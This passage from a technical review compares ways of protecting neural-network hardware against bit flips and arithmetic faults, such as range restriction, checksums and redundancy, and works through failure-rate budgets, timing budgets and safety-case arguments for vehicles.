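| Range restriction | values outside the bounds | roughly | wrong values within the bounds, the last layer | memory traffic, recording the bounds | the model and typical inputs |
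| Checksum | wrong sums in a matrix multiplication | single errors; otherwise after a retry | errors smaller than the tolerance, nonlinear steps | memory traffic | the framework or GPU program |
| Error-correcting memory | flipped bits in stored data | one bit per word | arithmetic errors, many flips in one word | storage, some speed | suitable memory |
| Hash and reload | any changed weight | yes, from a clean copy | arithmetic errors, answers given before the next check | memory traffic | the loading software |
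| Hardened circuits | often nothing, because they mask the error | usually | all other circuits | area and power | the chip design |
| Switchable redundant mode | differences between two halves of a chip | after a retry | permanent faults, shared inputs | time and energy for that layer, some area | a special accelerator |
| Second chip | almost any difference in the answer | with a retry or a third result | defects common to both chips | hardware and energy | a second device |

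Teams often have to choose a protection method based on which parts of the system they can change, before they consider fault coverage. Tedeschi and colleagues note that software methods leave the chip unchanged, while hardware methods change the circuits but usually not the software. For example, a company that rents GPUs can add a range check to its software, but it can't harden the chip's latches.

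The details of a method can also change which errors it misses. *ESupNNet* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in stored weights, warns that checksums don't protect weights if the program recalculates the weight sums after an error.

### Five software methods in the same test

Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on five small image classifiers in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*. The networks were LeNet-5, MnasNet, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Two of the methods were Ranger and triplication of every sum of products. The other three work as follows:

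- **Adaptive Clipper** replaces each ReLU with a bounded function and retrains the network.
- **Swap ReLU6** limits activations to 6 and does so before normalisation, which could otherwise spread a large error.
- **The median filter** replaces each value entering a layer with the median of three neighbouring values.

The researchers flipped a single bit in a 32-bit weight to simulate a permanent memory fault, and flipped the same bit in many activations within small blocks to simulate a defective arithmetic unit in a GPU. They report corrupting up to 16% of activations in the second case. But they corrupted at most 4% of the blocks and 4% of the activations in each, which is 0.16% of all activations.

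They conclude that range restriction did best, with "up to 58.23% greater mitigation effectiveness". This figure, from Adaptive Clipper in LeNet-5, is the rise in the share of weight errors that left the output unchanged. Most of the additional errors in that share had previously changed only the scores, not the label. Harmful errors fell from 3.31% to 0.85%, a reduction of about three quarters.

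The ranking was different in ResNet18. The table shows the share of weight errors that did harm.

| Method | LeNet-5 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31% | 9.87% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 0.85% | 8.87% |
| Ranger | 0.97% | 8.68% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 1.84% | 3.52% |
| Median filter | 1.60% | 1.06% |

Triplication is missing from the table because it masked every weight error. Each copy had its own weights, so a flipped bit affected only one of the three results.

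The median filter and Swap ReLU6 lowered ResNet18's error-free accuracy from 85.72% to about 76% and 77%, respectively, although they look best for that network. With activation errors, Swap ReLU6 averaged 71%, slightly worse than no protection, while Ranger averaged 80.39% and triplication 81.64%. In MnasNet with activation errors, Ranger was up to 1% less accurate than no protection, and triplication was up to 17.9% more accurate. Bounds made almost no difference to the share of weight errors that were harmful in MobileNetV2, which already limits its activations to 6.

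The main argument for range restriction is therefore its low overhead. Esposito and colleagues found that Adaptive Clipper increased the number of operations by at most 3.52%, Ranger by 7.54%, the median filter by 11.7% and triplication by almost 200%. Ranger also needs no retraining, whereas three of the five networks failed to reach acceptable accuracy with the median filter. Ranger is a sensible first method to try on an image classifier, but its benefit has to be measured on that network.

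### A failure budget for one layer

For arithmetic faults in a layer,

remaining failure rate = fault rate × chance of harm × (1 − coverage).

Suppose faults strike a layer's arithmetic at 1,000 FIT (faults per billion hours), and the chance of harm is 14.92%, the average share of errors that changed the label without Ranger in Chen and colleagues' tests. Ranger cut that share to 0.44%, so its coverage is 1 − 0.44/14.92, or about 97%. The layer would cause about 149 failures per billion hours without protection and about 4.4 with Ranger.

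That is below the 10 FIT limit for road vehicles, but this one layer would use almost half of the whole chip's allowance. At a fault rate of 5,000 FIT, Ranger would leave 22 failures per billion hours. A second protection would then have to prevent at least 55% of those failures to reach the limit, and more to allow for failures in the rest of the chip.

The measured rates are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues injected 3,000 errors into each of their larger networks. If 0.44% of 3,000 errors do harm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.7%. At 5,000 FIT, the true failure rate could be from about 10 to 34 failures per billion hours.

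Other kinds of fault need their own calculation, and the failure rates that remain after protection are added to get the total. If wrong weights in memory cause another 20 FIT, better protection of the arithmetic can't bring the total below 20 FIT.

### A time budget

In Chen and colleagues' example of a car, the object detector runs for 25.5 of every 33 milliseconds. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds for protection, or about 29% of the detector's running time. The real margin is smaller because some frames take longer than others.

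Suppose the sensitive layer takes 20% of the detector's running time, or 5.1 milliseconds, and a checksum adds 10% to the layer's time. Range restriction adds 2.4% to the whole detector's running time. The table compares the second protections.

| Protection | Time without an error | Time after an error in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Range restriction only | 26.1 ms | 26.1 ms |
| With the layer duplicated | 31.2 ms | 36.3 ms |
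| With the layer triplicated | 36.3 ms | 36.3 ms |
| With a checksum on the layer | 26.6 ms | 32.2 ms |

Duplication meets the deadline only when the two results agree, because a third calculation to settle a disagreement takes too long. It could still be useful if the car can safely skip a frame. The checksum leaves enough time to repeat the layer once. Designers of a system with a deadline should therefore compare how long each option takes when an error occurs, which papers on protection seldom report.

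### Combining protections with different gaps

If one protection misses 10% of harmful errors and another also misses 10%, together they miss 1% only if their misses are independent. They would miss 10% if both fail on the same errors, and none if they always fail on different ones. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

The last factor usually differs from the published figure. For example, a checksum in bfloat16 detected 76% of flips in exponent bits but at most 5% of flips in fraction bits. Applying the 76% to the 22 FIT left by range restriction suggests that about 5 FIT would remain. But if the remaining failures come from errors too small to exceed its bounds, a detection rate of 5% would leave about 21 FIT. If they come from large values that still do harm after clipping, a checksum that runs before the clipping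 should catch most of them. Engineers can measure the factor by injecting errors with the first protection on, then testing the second on the errors that still do harm.

Range restriction combines well with duplication of the last layer, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Suppose errors in the earlier layers cause 90 failures per billion hours and errors in the last layer cause 10. Bounds that prevent 97% of the failures from the earlier layers and none of those from the last layer leave 2.7 + 10 = 12.7 failures per billion hours. Duplicating the last layer, which adds little computation, reduces the total to about 2.7 if every retry succeeds.

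Different protections can also cover different parts of the same layer. For example, the attention program by Dai and colleagues uses checksums for the matrix products and range restriction for parts of softmax.

### Searching for the smallest chip

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues used a search program to configure their design, which has a main array and a small array that recomputes sensitive neurons. The designer sets limits on lost accuracy, running time and memory traffic. The program searches for the smallest chip that meets these limits by varying how many neurons to recompute and how many bits to protect. It uses Bayesian optimisation, in which the results of earlier trials guide which design to try next.

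The tests used 8-bit versions of VGG16 and ResNet50. Accuracy could fall by at most 3% when one bit in 10,000 flipped, and by at most 5% at twice that rate. Running time and memory traffic could each rise by at most 10%.

Triplicating whole sensitive layers on the existing circuits needed no extra hardware but nearly doubled the running time. Protecting the high-order bits in every unit added no running time but needed a lot of chip area. The search selected a design that recomputes the most sensitive 5% of neurons in the small array, protecting the top two or three bits there and only the top bit in the main array. This increased memory traffic by 8.2% for VGG16 and 9.9% for ResNet50, close to the limit. Recomputing 10% of neurons would have exceeded that limit.

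The best designs needed less than 5% more area for modest accuracy requirements but more than 40% for strict ones. These figures cover only the arithmetic arrays. The error rates were also extreme, since one flipped bit in 10,000 means about 20,000 flipped bits in ResNet50's weights alone. The study is therefore better evidence that the protections should be chosen together than of how much area a chip would need under ordinary conditions.

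Later work applied the idea to language models, mostly to save energy. *CREATE* combines three measures for agents in which a language model plans a task and a smaller network controls each movement:

1. A circuit removes the very large errors that low voltage causes.
2. A mathematical rotation of the planner's weights changes how its activations are distributed, because a few very large normal values had made it sensitive to the smaller errors that remained.
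3. The chip adjusts the controller's voltage to the current step of the task.

The first two measures work well together because they have different gaps. Xie, Wan and colleagues report energy savings at unchanged task quality, but their main test was an agent playing Minecraft, with at least 100 attempts per trial. If 90% of 100 attempts succeed, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a small loss of quality could go unnoticed.

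*The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) reports a checksum design that saves 23% to 24% of energy. Its area and power figures match Xie and colleagues' results for ReaLM, so it doesn't look like independent confirmation of those results.

### Protection that adapts to the input

After an error, a neural network is more likely to misread some images than others. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small network to predict which inputs and layers are vulnerable, and their system runs checksums only on those. The predictor was more than 95% accurate on several of the tasks tested.

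The method needed 42.12% less extra arithmetic on average than protecting a fixed set of layers, and 59.19% less than protecting everything. The effect on total running time was much smaller. For the object detector YOLO, the times per image were:

| | Protect everything | Adaptive protection |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 11.646 ms | 11.646 ms |
| Predictor | – | 0.310 ms |
| Checksums | 1.621 ms | 0.565 ms |
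| Total | 13.267 ms | 12.521 ms |

The total fell by 5.62%, the largest reduction among the five tests. The smallest was 3.08%. Xue and colleagues did not give running times for protecting a fixed set of layers, so there is no equivalent figure in milliseconds for the 42.12%.

Adaptive protection reduces average time and energy use but doesn't help with a strict deadline. If the predictor marks every layer as vulnerable for a difficult image, YOLO has to run both the predictor and all the checksums. This takes about 13.6 milliseconds, which is longer than always protecting every layer. A wrong prediction can also leave a vulnerable image without checks.

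### What a safety case adds to an average

An average can hide a case that fails much more often. Ranger's 0.44% is an average over image classifiers, but the steering network Dave still gave wrong angles in 7.35% of runs. At 1,000 FIT, that would be about 74 failures per billion hours instead of 4.4.

The errors a detector misses can also be the worst ones. Rahaman and colleagues tested two circuits for detecting changed 8-bit weights. One detects every single-bit flip, but the other misses every flip of the sign bit, because that flip changes the weight by exactly 128 and leaves the check value the same. Even if the second circuit caught all other flips, it would detect 87.5% of random single-bit flips but miss the largest change one flip can cause.

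A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Geissler and colleagues drafted parts of one for range restriction in image classifiers. They calculate risk as

risk = Σ P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity,

summed over the types of fault. This slightly overstates the risk if both protections can fail on the same error, which is a reasonable direction in which to err.

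The argument needs evidence that the system detects harmful errors, that it mitigates them, and that the remaining errors are no more severe than before. For the third claim, the researchers used traffic-camera images and counted a mistake as dangerous if the network labelled a road user as a less vulnerable kind or as background. When weights were wrong, the most common dangerous mistake was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and clipping to zero prevented more than 99% of these mistakes. When activations were wrong, it prevented more than 91% of the most common dangerous mistakes.

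Geissler and colleagues also list the assumptions on which the argument depends:

- The network is a finished classifier, and its inputs resemble the test data.
- Separate, suitable data are available for setting the bounds.
- The user has defined what "sufficiently safe" means.
- The rate of soft errors is known.
- The injected bit flips represent real soft errors.
- The number format has eight exponent bits.
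- The system can repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback after an infinity or NaN.

The argument therefore doesn't directly apply to a language model in float16, which has five exponent bits, or to a chip with a permanent defect. The fallback matters even for image classifiers, because with ten wrong weights, 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs produced an infinity or NaN despite range restriction. In a car, the fallback would also have to fit within the time budget.

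Chen and colleagues saw no wrong labels in LeNet with Ranger, but a test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If n independent runs produce no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 5,000 runs can show only that it is below 0.06%. Showing the same limit for each of the 11 classes in the traffic-camera data would take 55,000 runs.
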